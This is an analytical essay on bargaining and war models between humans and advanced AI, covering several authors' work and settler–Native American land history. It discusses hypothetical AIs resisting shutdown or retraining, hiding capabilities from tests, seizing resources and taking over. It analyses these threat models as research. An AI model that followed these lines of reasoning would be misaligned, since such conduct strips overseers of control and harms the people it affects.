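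In the model, one AI and one human population bargain over how to divide resources such as land and energy, and the AI keeps what it produces. In making his case for high wages in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith instead assumed that humans own the AIs and receive their profits, though he worried that AIs might one day successfully demand to own themselves.

### The terms of the bargain

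Capability is how much the AI achieves with each unit of resources, for instance how many paperclips it makes from a tonne of steel. Independence is the fraction of that output it would still achieve if humans supplied nothing, so an AI with an independence of 0.7 would lose 30 per cent of its output without human help. Care is the weight the AI gives to human welfare relative to its own goal. It runs from 0, for an AI indifferent to people, to 1, for an AI that wants only what is good for them. Each side can also harm the other if they fail to agree. Humans might sabotage power stations, and the AI might seize land or outbid people for food and energy.

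A party's disagreement point is what it has if bargaining fails. For humans, this may be much worse than their baseline, Mohseni's term for what they had before AI. Suppose people had a living standard of 100 before AI and would fall to 50 without an agreement. They would accept a deal that gave them 60, even though they would have been better off if nobody had built the AI. When economists say that both sides gain from a bargain, they are comparing the human outcome with 50, not 100. The model is about when humans can get back to 100.

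### What an indifferent AI will pay

Take an AI that has an independence of 0.8 and doesn't care about humans, and suppose there are 100 units of resources. If it leaves humans nothing, it has all 100 units but gets only 80 per cent as much from each. That is as good for the AI as having 80 units and human help. It will therefore give up at most 20 units for the help. If θ stands for independence,

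largest share an indifferent AI will leave to humans = 1 − θ.

An AI's capability doesn't affect the share it gives up, because capability multiplies its output equally with and without humans. An AI a thousand times more capable but no more independent would give up the same share.

The share of resources that humans need depends on how productively they can use it. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need a tenth of all resources to live as well as they did before. Exchange can then protect them only while independence is below 0.9.

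| Independence | Most the AI will leave to humans, out of 100 units | Can humans who need 10 units get back to their baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 20 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 10 | Only if the AI gains nothing |
| 0.95 | 5 | No |
| 1 | 0 | No |

The row for 0.95 shows why comparative advantage isn't enough to protect humans. They still add something to the AI's output, so both sides can gain from trade, but the AI will pay at most half of what humans need.

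The calculation also gives the AI all 100 units if there is no deal. It therefore describes an AI that is already able to take everything, and human resistance comes in only as a cost. Let γ be the damage humans can do if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the AI's full output. Humans can then get back to their baseline only if

share humans need < 1 − θ + γ.

Mohseni expects γ to shrink as AIs improve. If humans can destroy 2 units of output, that is a fifth of what an AI with a capability of 10 can produce, enough to secure a tenth of the resources even from a fully independent AI. At a capability of 100, the same 2 units are only a fiftieth, which is too little. But some kinds of damage grow with capability. Sabotage that cut off a third of an AI's electricity might reduce its output by about a third however capable it was, so γ would fall only if the AI also got better at protecting its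 power supply.

Even when a good deal is possible, humans may not get it. Suppose they need at least 5 units of resources to supply anything. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give them only those 5, unless they could do better by refusing. Under the welfare formula in Mohseni's examples, people who get 5 units but need 10 to be as well off as they were before AI end up about 38 per cent worse off. This can happen even if the AI could produce nothing without them.

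In a computer search over about 16,000 combinations of the variables, a deal that would protect humans even if the AI did not care about them was possible in 62 per cent of cases, but bargaining produced one in only 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges that Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities. The gap between them comes from the AI's bargaining power. In the model, this is separate from the AI's independence from humans, but in practice an AI that would be ruined without humans might struggle to get such favourable terms.

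### How much AIs still need people

The theorem does not predict when an AI will become more independent of humans. Mohseni assumes that an AI's independence, its bargaining power, and the harm a failed bargain would do to humans all rise with its capability. These are forecasts, and Mohseni acknowledges that the paper does not show that they are true. Without them, a very capable AI could go on needing people indefinitely.

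Cotra describes fully self-sufficient AIs as ones that could go on making copies of themselves even if every human suddenly died. They would need robots to repair power lines, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and put up buildings to house the chips. They would also have to find new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran out. In early 2026, she thought it more likely than not that AIs would reach this point within ten years.

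*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate about that forecast between Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee puts the chance that AI will be self-sufficient within 20 years below 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. He says robots still lack anything like a human hand, and a robot that breaks down every week is useless however clever its software. He also doubts that anybody has written down everything that chip workers in Taiwan know. Cotra thinks that software limits robots more than hardware does, and that companies short of chips will pay to automate the factories.

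Lee expects robots to do 95 to 99 per cent of most jobs while people do the rest. If the human part were indispensable, AIs could produce almost nothing without people, so their independence would be near zero even though people did very little of the work. AIs that could survive alone but produced only half as much without people would have an independence of 0.5, and they would still have reason to pay for human help.

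Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people, and she wants researchers to map who they are and track how the number shrinks. The number matters because an AI that needed only a few hundred people could bribe or coerce them. Cotra also points out that AIs might take over the world and keep control while still needing humans for physical work. Those humans would be like Olson's taxpayers, whose ruler has a reason to keep them productive but not to make them rich.

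### How much care would replace the need for humans

When the AI no longer needs humans and they can't threaten it, it leaves them something only if it cares about them. Mohseni's examples put human welfare on a scale from 0 to 1, with life before AI at about 0.63. Giving humans a tenth of the resources costs the AI a tenth of its output. This is 1 unit at a capability of 10 and 100 units at a capability of 1,000. The AI prefers this to giving nothing only if 0.63 of human welfare matters more to it than the lost output. With care α, capability κ and needed share *x*, the least care that could be enough satisfies

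α × 0.63 = (1 − α) × κ*x*, so α = κ*x* ÷ (κ*x* + 0.63).

| AI capability | Least care if humans always need a tenth of resources | Least care if human productivity grows as fast as AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

These minimums hold however the two sides divide the gains from a deal. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power must care more about people, 0.73 instead of 0.61, because it stops giving once it values keeping the next unit more than the benefit to people.

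The care of 0.99 that Mohseni describes as near-perfect alignment depends partly on the choice of units. At a capability of 1,000, the AI has to value one unit of human welfare about 158 times as much as one unit of its own output. If life before AI scored 630 instead of 0.63, the same behaviour would require a care of only 0.14. The more reliable finding is that the weight the AI must place on human welfare grows in proportion to its capability when humans' needs stay the same.

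That finding assumes the AI's goal is insatiable, like always wanting more paperclips, so the resources humans need become ever more valuable to the AI relative to their value to people. If the goal instead has a maximum value that doesn't grow with capability, the minimum care required in the same example is 0.14 at every level of capability. In the computer search, 42 per cent of cases required a care of between 0.9 and 0.9999 when goals were insatiable, compared with none when they were not.

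### Whether growth makes humans cheap to keep

The last column of the table shows what happens if human productivity keeps pace. At a capability of 1,000, people would need only a thousandth of all resources, and the minimum care would still be 0.61. Mohseni accepts this but doubts that human productivity can continue to keep pace, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far.

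In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates that human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Mohseni's model supports his view that an indifferent superintelligence would not spare even that much, because a fully independent AI in the model loses output on every unit it gives away.

Opinions differ more about AIs that care a little about humans. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources it could eventually reach by less than a billionth. An extremely small amount of care could therefore prevent most deaths from the expansion. Their guess is still that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of all people on average, partly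 because killing people might help the AIs win.

Much of the disagreement between this view and Mohseni's is about how an AI's care for humans might change with its wealth. If the AI's goal has a fixed maximum value and humans need a billionth of all resources, the formula gives a minimum care of about two billionths. For an AI with an insatiable goal, the amount it gives up matters, however small a fraction of its wealth that is. If a planet's worth of metal would make a trillion paperclips, sparing the planet means making a trillion fewer paperclips, whether the AI owns one solar system or a billion. Nobody knows which kind of care training would produce.

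Survival is also a lower standard than the baseline in Mohseni's model. Redwood Research points out that an AI could keep people alive in a shelter after boiling the oceans, but those people would be far below that baseline.

### An AI that leaves people alone

An AI that no longer needs humans might ignore them. Barnett (2024) proposes legal rights for AIs in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, and in the discussion under the post he compares future humans to today's hunter-gatherers. He argues that as people lose influence, AIs will find it easier to harm them but have less reason to, since people will no longer be an obstacle.

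Mohseni agrees that humans keep their baseline if the AI can get everything it wants without touching what they have. But an AI with insatiable goals would want what humans have too, and it could outbid them for it without a war. Hunter-gatherers are not a very reassuring example, because farms now cover much of the land they once used.

Barnett illustrates a similar danger with the example of people clearing forests without meaning to harm the animals. He thinks humans would fare better than animals because they can negotiate agreements and might upgrade their own minds to keep up with AI. Upgrading could make humans useful again, but negotiating would help much less, since the AI would still offer no more than human cooperation was worth to it.

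Humans may also want to be able to correct the AI. Correction interferes with whatever the AI is doing, so this creates a need for care even if the AI's goal is limited. Suppose control counts for half of human welfare, the AI is achieving its goal completely, and full control would let people correct it half the time. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power then needs a care of at least 0.5 to accept correction. If full control let people correct it every time, it would need at least 0.67. By Mohseni's reasoning, better oversight therefore requires a more caring AI, which counts against the hope that oversight will make up for a lack of care.

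### Rival AIs and replaceable people

Hanson expects many AIs of similar ability, and in this model competition between them helps humans. If several AIs want human help and only one can have it, they raise their offers until the winner gains nothing from the deal. Humans then get the whole 1 − θ. At an independence of 0.8, humans get 20 units, twice the 10 they need in the example. At 0.95 they get only 5, however many AIs compete. Mohseni adds that copies of one model, or AIs run by one company, might bargain as a single party.

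Competition among humans weakens their bargaining position. Suppose an AI can't do without a certain mineral, and two identical countries can each supply all it needs. If one asks for a good price, the other can undercut it, and this continues until the seller gets no more than it would without a deal. Both countries then fall below their baseline, no matter how badly the AI needs the mineral. They could avoid this by forming a cartel. Lee's workers who do the last 1 per cent of each job would face the same problem unless they organised, because the AI would need some workers but no particular worker.

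Whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere does much better. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5 per cent of the population controls the AI's computing power. This elite stays above its baseline without any care from the AI until independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs a care level of 0.81 to stay above their baseline when independence is only 0.5. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that ordinary people bargain less effectively and lose more if talks fail. If they matched the elite in both respects, they too would need no care at an independence of 0.5. The example suggests that controlling chips to keep AI safe might protect only the people who hold them.

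### Whether caring AIs would last

AIs that don't care about humans may outcompete AIs that do. Suppose a caring variant leaves humans 10 per cent of its resources, an uncaring one leaves them nothing, and each grows in proportion to what it keeps. The uncaring variant spreads unless it expects to lose at least 10 per cent of its resources in penalties. If monitors catch half of the uncaring AIs, the penalty has to be at least 20 per cent of an AI's resources.

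AIs may do the monitoring themselves, and Mohseni shows that this creates a tipping point. Suppose monitors catch half of the uncaring AIs when nearly all AIs are caring, and take half the resources of each one they catch. Uncaring AIs then die out if they make up less than 60 per cent of the population. Above that share, too few honest monitors remain, and the uncaring AIs take over.

One generous AI wouldn't solve the problem. Each AI that cares somewhat about humans would prefer that another AI support them, and AIs that support humans grow more slowly than those that don't. If even one AI with resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls to the baseline or below.

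These results assume that an AI spreads by keeping resources. Today, companies decide which models to copy, and they mostly copy the ones customers will pay for. Mohseni counts these choices as a form of penalty, more like breeding domestic animals than natural selection. The assumption would be more realistic if AIs owned property and paid for their own computing power.

Developers also have to recognise a dangerous AI before they can restrain it. Suppose humans would shut down any AI they knew to be highly capable, such AIs are fairly rare, and tests expose 40 per cent of those that hide their ability. An AI that values staying in operation at 10 units will hide its ability if it loses less than 6 units by doing so, because it has a 60 per cent chance of avoiding exposure. A caring AI will do the same, so catching an AI hiding its ability wouldn't prove that it was misaligned. Mohseni therefore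 advises against basing shutdown decisions on capability alone. Mohseni also recommends binding AIs to future terms while humans can still stop their development, because an AI might not keep its promises once it is stronger (the commitment problem).

Laws could protect humans who are no longer useful, but someone would have to enforce those laws. If AIs remain tools, protection depends on whether their human owners care about other people. If AIs act for themselves, Mohseni argues, the enforcer must be either another AI, in which case protection depends on whether that AI cares about humans, or a restraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

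This gives too little attention to Hanson's version of the argument, in which AIs uphold property law because they need it among themselves, even if they don't care about humans. In the formula, their penalties would add to γ, the AI's loss if bargaining fails. If humans needed a tenth of all resources, penalties would deter a fully independent AI from robbing them only if it expected to lose more than a tenth of its output. The model doesn't cover whether other AIs would bother to punish it.

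## Costly conflict: why humans and AIs might fight although both would lose

War harms both sides, yet states still fight. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon proposed an explanation that political scientists still use, the bargaining model of war. The model gives economists their clearest reason to expect peace between humans and AIs. It also helps explain when that peace would break down, and when it would last but leave humans with very little.

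### What each side would accept

In an illustrative example, an AI and humanity are dividing everything there is, which counts as 1. If they fight, the AI wins with probability 0.6 and the winner takes everything. Whoever wins, fighting costs the AI 0.1 and humans 0.15. On average, war gives

the AI: 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5

humans: 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25.

The AI prefers any deal that gives it more than 0.5. Humans prefer any deal that leaves them more than 0.25, so they would let the AI have up to 0.75. Every split that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.75 is better than war for both. The width of that range, 0.25, is the combined cost of the war, so a deal is possible whenever fighting is costly.

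The baker on the island could only attack or trade at the market price, and attacked when the chance of winning was 90 per cent. In Fearon's model, the fisher could prevent the attack by handing over food worth a little more than 6.6 loaves, which is how much more the baker would get from fighting than from trading. As in the jungle economy, peace can therefore mean that the weaker side gives up property under threat. Humans own nearly everything today, and an AI with a 0.6 chance of winning could demand half of their property without a fight.

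The most that humans can keep in any deal is

1 − the AI's chance of winning + the AI's cost of fighting.

| AI's chance of winning | AI's cost of fighting | Most that humans can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

This formula doesn't include humans' losses from war, which only make them readier to accept a bad deal. In the last row, both sides still prefer a deal to war, but humans keep at most one part in 500. A forecast of peace can therefore be correct even if humans lose almost everything.

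In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AIs roughly as powerful as humans. He leaves out much stronger AIs because, he says, such models don't apply when one side is far more powerful, as when people step on anthills. He sees a significant risk of war even between near equals, since humans and AIs may be unable to trust each other's promises or agree on who would win.

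### Promises that a growing AI could not keep

A commitment problem arises when a party cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it has grown stronger. Suppose there are two equal periods, each with 1 unit to divide, and the losses from war are the same as before. The AI would win a war today with probability 0.3 and a war in the next period with probability 0.95. Whoever wins a war today gets everything in both periods.

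If humans fight now, they win with probability 0.7 and expect

2 × 0.7 − 0.15 = 1.25.

If they wait, the most they can get today is the whole unit. In the next period, the AI could get 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 by fighting. It will accept no less, so humans will keep at most 0.15. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.15 = 1.15.

Humans attack now, even if the AI offers them everything today. Humans expect 1.25 from this war and the AI expects 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5, so together they get 1.75 of the 2 units. Both would do better if the AI took nothing today and left humans 0.3 in the next period, since humans would then get 1.3 in total and the AI 0.7. But in that next period, the AI could get 0.85 by fighting instead of the agreed 0.7. Humans can foresee this, so they don't believe the promise.

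If the AI's chance rose only to 0.8, it would settle for 0.7 in the next period and humans could keep up to 0.3. Waiting could then be worth 1.3 to them, so peace would be possible. The AI would gain too, because 0.7 is more than the 0.5 it expects from a war today. An AI in this position would be better off if something stopped it from growing too strong. Goldstein recommends capping increases in AI capabilities.

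Political scientists call an attack on a rising rival a preventive war. Goldstein's examples include Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and, on one theory, Germany's decision to go to war in 1914 to stop Russia from becoming stronger. Fearon argued in later work that rational parties may be able to keep reaching bargains as power shifts gradually, so sudden jumps are more dangerous. Goldstein expects jumps in AI because some abilities have appeared abruptly as developers trained larger models, and because AIs may speed up AI research.

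Some deals would shift the balance of power. Goldstein compares disputes over an off-switch to disputes over high ground such as the Golan Heights, where whoever holds it has the advantage in the next war. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation. In the two-period example, a switch that kept the AI's chance of winning at 0.3 would remove the humans' reason to attack. But the AI would need to trust humans not to use the switch, so humans would have to make a credible promise not to.

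The example treats humanity as a single player that sees the danger in time. Developers can still shut down today's AIs with little loss, so a humanity that reasoned this way would stop building stronger ones now. It hasn't, partly because the companies and countries building AI compete with one another, and partly because many people don't expect AIs to become that powerful. The model may better predict how governments would react after a frightening incident, when they would have less time and the AIs would be harder to switch off.

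### Disagreement about who would win

A deal also requires the two sides to have similar views of their chances. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.8, humans put it at 0.5, and war costs the same as before. The AI refuses anything below 0.7 and humans offer at most 0.65, so they fight. With these costs, no deal is possible if the AI's estimate exceeds the humans' by more than 0.25. Uncertainty alone doesn't cause war in this model, because two sides with little idea who would win can still bargain if both put the AI's chance at 0.5.

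Goldstein gives many reasons why an AI's military strength would be hard to judge. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely an AI is to win a war. Humans and AIs have never fought one, and they might fight over computer networks rather than land. Biological weapons might have no effect on an AI. Researchers have little insight into how an AI will pursue its goals, and AIs often behave unexpectedly in situations unlike their training.

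Most of these are reasons for uncertainty, but Goldstein recognises that war requires disagreement. He says that humans and AIs may analyse the same evidence differently, and that each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms. These differences in analysis could also make both sides too pessimistic, which would make a deal easier to reach. Human overconfidence is more worrying because it can only make a deal harder to reach. Goldstein expects many people to go on thinking of AIs as docile slaves, and people who are certain of winning see no need to negotiate.

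In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an episode of his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan wondered whether humans and AIs should hold simulated wars to learn who would win a real one. He then suggested that good tests of AI capabilities could give similar information with less tension. Goldstein also wants better tests. But an AI that expects to grow stronger has a reason to do badly on them, because humans who learned how fast it was improving might attack at once. Solving the information problem could therefore make the commitment problem worse.

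Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies limit wars by stopping at boundaries obvious to both sides, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. These limits work best when both sides have something similar to lose. An army may spare enemy cities to protect its own, but AIs may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be in human cities.

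Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster that humans would destroy if AIs destroyed the city. These ideas conflict with his proposals to give AIs varied designs and have them identify with existing countries. Those proposals are meant to make it hard for AIs to act together, and an AI state would make it easier.

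### Contracts between humans and AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Virginia Law Review, 2026), Salib and Goldstein argue that the law could make peace more likely by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They reject present law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A developer whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 per cent, so the developer will shut down or retrain the first. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist, and if it did, the police and government would side with the developer.

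In the first model, each side chooses once between attacking the other and ignoring it. For humans, attacking includes shutting an AI down or retraining it, and for an AI it means permanently disempowering humans.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking back and nothing by ignoring them. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for humans, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by keeping the peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and any payoffs in the same order would give the same result. But if attacking a peaceful opponent yielded less than 3,000, perhaps because the attack was likely to fail, mutual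 peace would also be an equilibrium.

Salib and Goldstein argue that new criminal penalties for AIs wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects humans to shut it down has nothing more to lose. They also consider a right not to be deleted, under which humans could still make AIs work for them. In their example, under this right, an AI that obeys gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by attacking, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

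This peace is fragile. If a surprise attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans have only 3,999 to share with an obedient AI, so they can't give it more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. Leaving the AI alone instead of exploiting it would also be dangerous, because it could then get 5,000 by attacking humans. And humans would be tempted to withdraw the right later, since everything the right gives the AI comes out of their share.

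Trade avoids that problem because both sides gain. Humans and AIs couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But a court could enforce a contract to supply computing time in return for a vaccine. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gets 1 without trade and 3 if both keep the contract. A party that cheats gets 5 if there is no court, but only 2 if the victim can sue, so both do better by keeping the contract.

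One such trade is worth far less than a successful attack, but an attack ends trade that could otherwise continue. If each side earns 3 per trade, each has earned 5,001 after 1,667 trades, more than the 5,000 from an attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that lasting trade can then replace war as the equilibrium.

### How much the peace depends on patience and trust

The figure of 1,667 assumes that a trade years from now is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that an AI that discounts the future would in general simply need more trades. That is true only of a very patient AI. With a discount factor of δ per round, an endless series of trades is worth

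3 ÷ (1 − δ).

At δ = 0.99, trade is worth at most 300, however many rounds follow, so the AI attacks. Trade is worth more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. That is a yearly discount factor of about 0.80 with one round a day, but above 0.99 with one round a month. Larger trades would lower the threshold for δ, to 0.94 if each round brought 300 instead of 3.

Peace also depends on how long the two sides expect their relationship to last. Salib and Goldstein note that peace requires a game with no known last round, yet their appendix gives an example with only three rounds. Each trade is worth 4, so three trades bring 12, and an attack brings 10. But in the example, an attacker's total is 10 even if it attacks in the third round, which leaves out the 8 it earned from the first two trades. With the 8 included, it would get 18 by attacking and 12 by trading. Both sides would then attack in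 the third round, and since each could foresee this, they would attack in the first.

Even if both sides are patient and the game has no last round, mutual attack remains an equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein call this game a stag hunt, in which both sides do best by cooperating, but cooperating is risky if the other side might not. An AI that trades while humans attack gets nothing, so whether it trades or attacks can depend on how much it trusts humans.

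| What lasting trade is worth to the AI | Chance of a human attack above which the AI attacks |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 5,500 | 33% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |

When trade is barely worth more than an attack, almost any suspicion leads to war. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant rights early, while AIs are still too weak to threaten anyone. Humans could still force AIs to work at that stage, so they would give something up by granting rights, and this would make their peaceful intentions more believable. The signal might weaken over time, however, because governments also face the commitment problem, and a later government could repeal the rights.

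Evidence from human societies gives the proposal some support. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims. They also cite a randomised experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 survey of research found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But in all these cases both sides were human, and neither could expect to become vastly more capable than the other within a few years.

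### AIs that need nothing from humans

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would give an AI no reason for peace if it could defeat humans while losing almost nothing and had nothing to gain from trading with them. They think only an extremely powerful AI would meet both conditions, because humans facing defeat could still destroy things it wanted, and comparative advantage can make even a much weaker trading partner useful.

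Their example is an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. Like Noah Smith, they think an AI short of chips might pay humans, in this case to maintain its servers. If it were short of energy instead, it would do better to take the power stations and, in the article's words, "let humans starve in the dark". Trade in raw materials doesn't solve this problem, because it stops once each material belongs to whoever values it most. After that, peace depends on whether human work is still worth buying for the AI.

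In Fearon's terms, such an AI has a chance of winning near 1 and a cost of fighting near 0. Salib and Goldstein suggest raising that cost with an emergency system that would cripple advanced chip production if an AI seized power. If the AI's chance of winning is 0.99, increasing its cost of fighting from 0.01 to 0.3 raises the largest share humans could keep from 0.02 to 0.31. The system would have to survive the AI's first strike, and the AI would have to believe that it worked.

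Rights could also help an AI reach that level of power, since it could spend its earnings on chips, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would bar AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from investing in weapons, and would make them report how they use their computing power. They would also deny AIs a general right to privacy or to copy themselves. If an AI owned property, a court could punish a minor offence by taking some of it instead of shutting the AI down. But these rules work only while courts can enforce them, and an AI close to escaping the courts' power would have the most reason to break them.

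Salib and Goldstein argue that giving an AI rights would at worst delay a war that would otherwise begin at once. This follows from their first model, in which both sides always attack. If humans could have kept the AI under control without granting it rights, or if peace was already possible, the delay could leave humans worse off, because it would give the AI time to become unbeatable.

### Objections from the AXRP interview

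Filan put several of these problems to Salib, starting with the future in which AIs no longer need humans. If both sides expect that future, humans have a reason to attack before it arrives, and AIs have a reason to attack before humans do. Filan compared this to an argument he attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that if the United States was going to bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow, it should do so today. Filan added that trade might make this worse, since an AI could use chips bought from humans to prepare for war.

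Salib agreed that a predictable end to trade in the near future would probably mean war now. He said the proposal works only if the end of trade is far off or uncertain, as it is for most countries. His example was the United States, which could easily seize Guatemala's natural resources by force but buys its coffee instead. Guatemala is an awkward choice, because the CIA organised a coup there in 1954 after a land reform took property from an American fruit company. Although the United States didn't annex the country, trade didn't prevent it from using force in that property dispute.

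Peace depends on this uncertainty, so better forecasts could do harm. If economists proved that human labour would be worthless to AIs in five years, the proof might start a war. Filan said that humans should perhaps avoid studying the question, or at least keep the answer from the AIs. Salib replied that knowing more would probably help on balance, since humans and AIs could use the years of profitable trade to agree on laws that kept humans useful for longer.

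Filan also asked who would pay to build an AI that was free to leave and work for somebody else. Salib suggested that the AI could owe its developer 15 or 20 per cent of its revenue until investors had earned a hundred times what they put in. This would work like a tax on the AI's trades and make peace less valuable to it. Salib accepted that this could make an AI attack if it had been nearly indifferent between peace and conflict.

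The proposal also conflicts with some current safety work. Many researchers want to monitor AIs so closely that even a misaligned one can do only what its developer wants. Salib and Goldstein's model counts this level of control as an attack. Salib thought it was probably fine for models as weak as GPT-4.5, but riskier once humans were unsure of winning a conflict. He would keep some monitoring to catch AIs that broke the law.

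Salib acknowledged that the model is very simple, with only two players and no discounting. Real companies might attack an AI that most people wanted to leave alone, and one AI might attack while others kept trading. Other AIs might also punish the attacker if they relied on the same property rules as humans.

### When fear of shutdown is enough

Denis Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates how much an AI would pay to remove the risk of shutdown. The AI earns 1 unit of reward per period while it runs. In the main example its discount factor is 0.99, and there is a 1 per cent chance in each period that humans shut it down for good. The two factors combine to 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so cooperating is worth

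1 ÷ (1 − 0.9801) = 50.25.

A takeover uses up one period and removes the risk from then on. Before subtracting its cost, it is worth

0.99 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 99.

The AI therefore takes over if it has to give up less than 48.75 periods of reward to do so. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance of shutdown, it would give up only about 3.7 periods. With a discount factor of 0.5, it wouldn't take over even if it had to give up nothing and the chance of shutdown was 50 per cent.

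Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt meant permanent shutdown, the AI in the main example would need at least a 51 per cent chance of success to attempt a takeover, even one with no other downside. Better defences could therefore keep it peaceful without changing its goals.

Patience makes this AI more dangerous, whereas it makes peace more likely in Thompson's taxation game and in Salib and Goldstein's model. The effect of patience depends on what the AI expects if it stays peaceful. A patient AI has a lot to lose from a war if it is sure of its future income, but if it expects humans to shut it down eventually, it has a lot to gain from stopping them.

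Saklakov also proves that no stable peace exists unless the AI would lose by taking over. If it would gain or break even, humans who know this shut it down first. But the proof keeps the risk of shutdown fixed even when humans have decided to trust the AI. If trust reduced that risk to zero, the AI would get 100 from cooperating and 99 from a takeover, so it would prefer peace.

Saklakov's AI wants only to keep running, so a believable promise not to shut it down would be enough to keep it from fighting. The AI in Salib and Goldstein's model also wants what humans own, so it would also have to expect to gain more from trading with humans than from taking their property.

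## Trade and seizure between settlers and Native Americans

European settlers in North America also had to choose between trading for property and taking it, and their advantage over Native Americans grew for more than two centuries. People on both sides of the AI debate cite this history. Yudkowsky treats it as a case in which trade failed to protect the weaker side. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026), a revised version of the zinc paper, cites an economic study of the same history as evidence that people can cooperate without a state governing them.

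In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), Anderson and McChesney asked why settlers and Native Americans mostly negotiated over land at first and mostly fought later, although both sides lost by fighting.

### When buying land is cheaper than fighting for it

Anderson and McChesney treat a land dispute much like a lawsuit that the parties can settle out of court. The terms each side will accept depend on what it expects from a fight, as in the bargaining model of war.

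Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tract of land is worth 100 both to settlers and to the tribe living on it. The settlers would win a war with probability 0.8, and the war would cost them 30 and the tribe 10. The tribe expects 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 from fighting, so it will sell for anything above 10. The settlers expect 0.8 × 100 − 30 = 50 from fighting, so they will pay up to 100 − 50 = 50 for the land.

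If the settlers become stronger, the price falls but the trade still happens. Suppose their chance of winning rises to 0.95 and their costs of fighting fall to 10. They will then pay at most 15. The tribe now expects to lose more by fighting than it could gain, so it would rather leave with nothing. *Raid or Trade?*, the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the paper, notes that tribes often did seem inclined to drop their claims when settlers first moved in.

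War becomes more likely when someone else pays the settlers' costs. If the federal government covers nine-tenths of them, fighting costs the settlers only 3, and they will pay at most 23 for the land. A tribe that agrees with the settlers about the odds will still sell. But a tribe that puts the settlers' chance of winning at 0.6 expects 30 from fighting and will not accept less, so the two sides cannot agree on a price.

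| Who pays for the settlers' war | Most the settlers will pay | Tribe's lowest price if it puts their chance at 0.8 | Tribe's lowest price if it puts their chance at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The settlers | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| Mostly the government | 23 | 10 | 30 |

The same mistake about the odds leads to war only when someone else pays for the settlers' wars. *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, in The American Conservative, gives better weapons as another reason fighting might become cheaper and raids more common.

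Negotiation can also fail. Anderson and McChesney point out that some western tribes were nomadic and had no leader who could hold every warrior to an agreement. Settlers had less reason to pay for peace with a tribe that couldn't guarantee it.

### Treaties, battles and the army

The record roughly fits the model. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes the journalist John Tierney's summary of Anderson and McChesney's findings. In each decade from 1790 to 1840, treaties far outnumbered battles. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply and treaties stopped.

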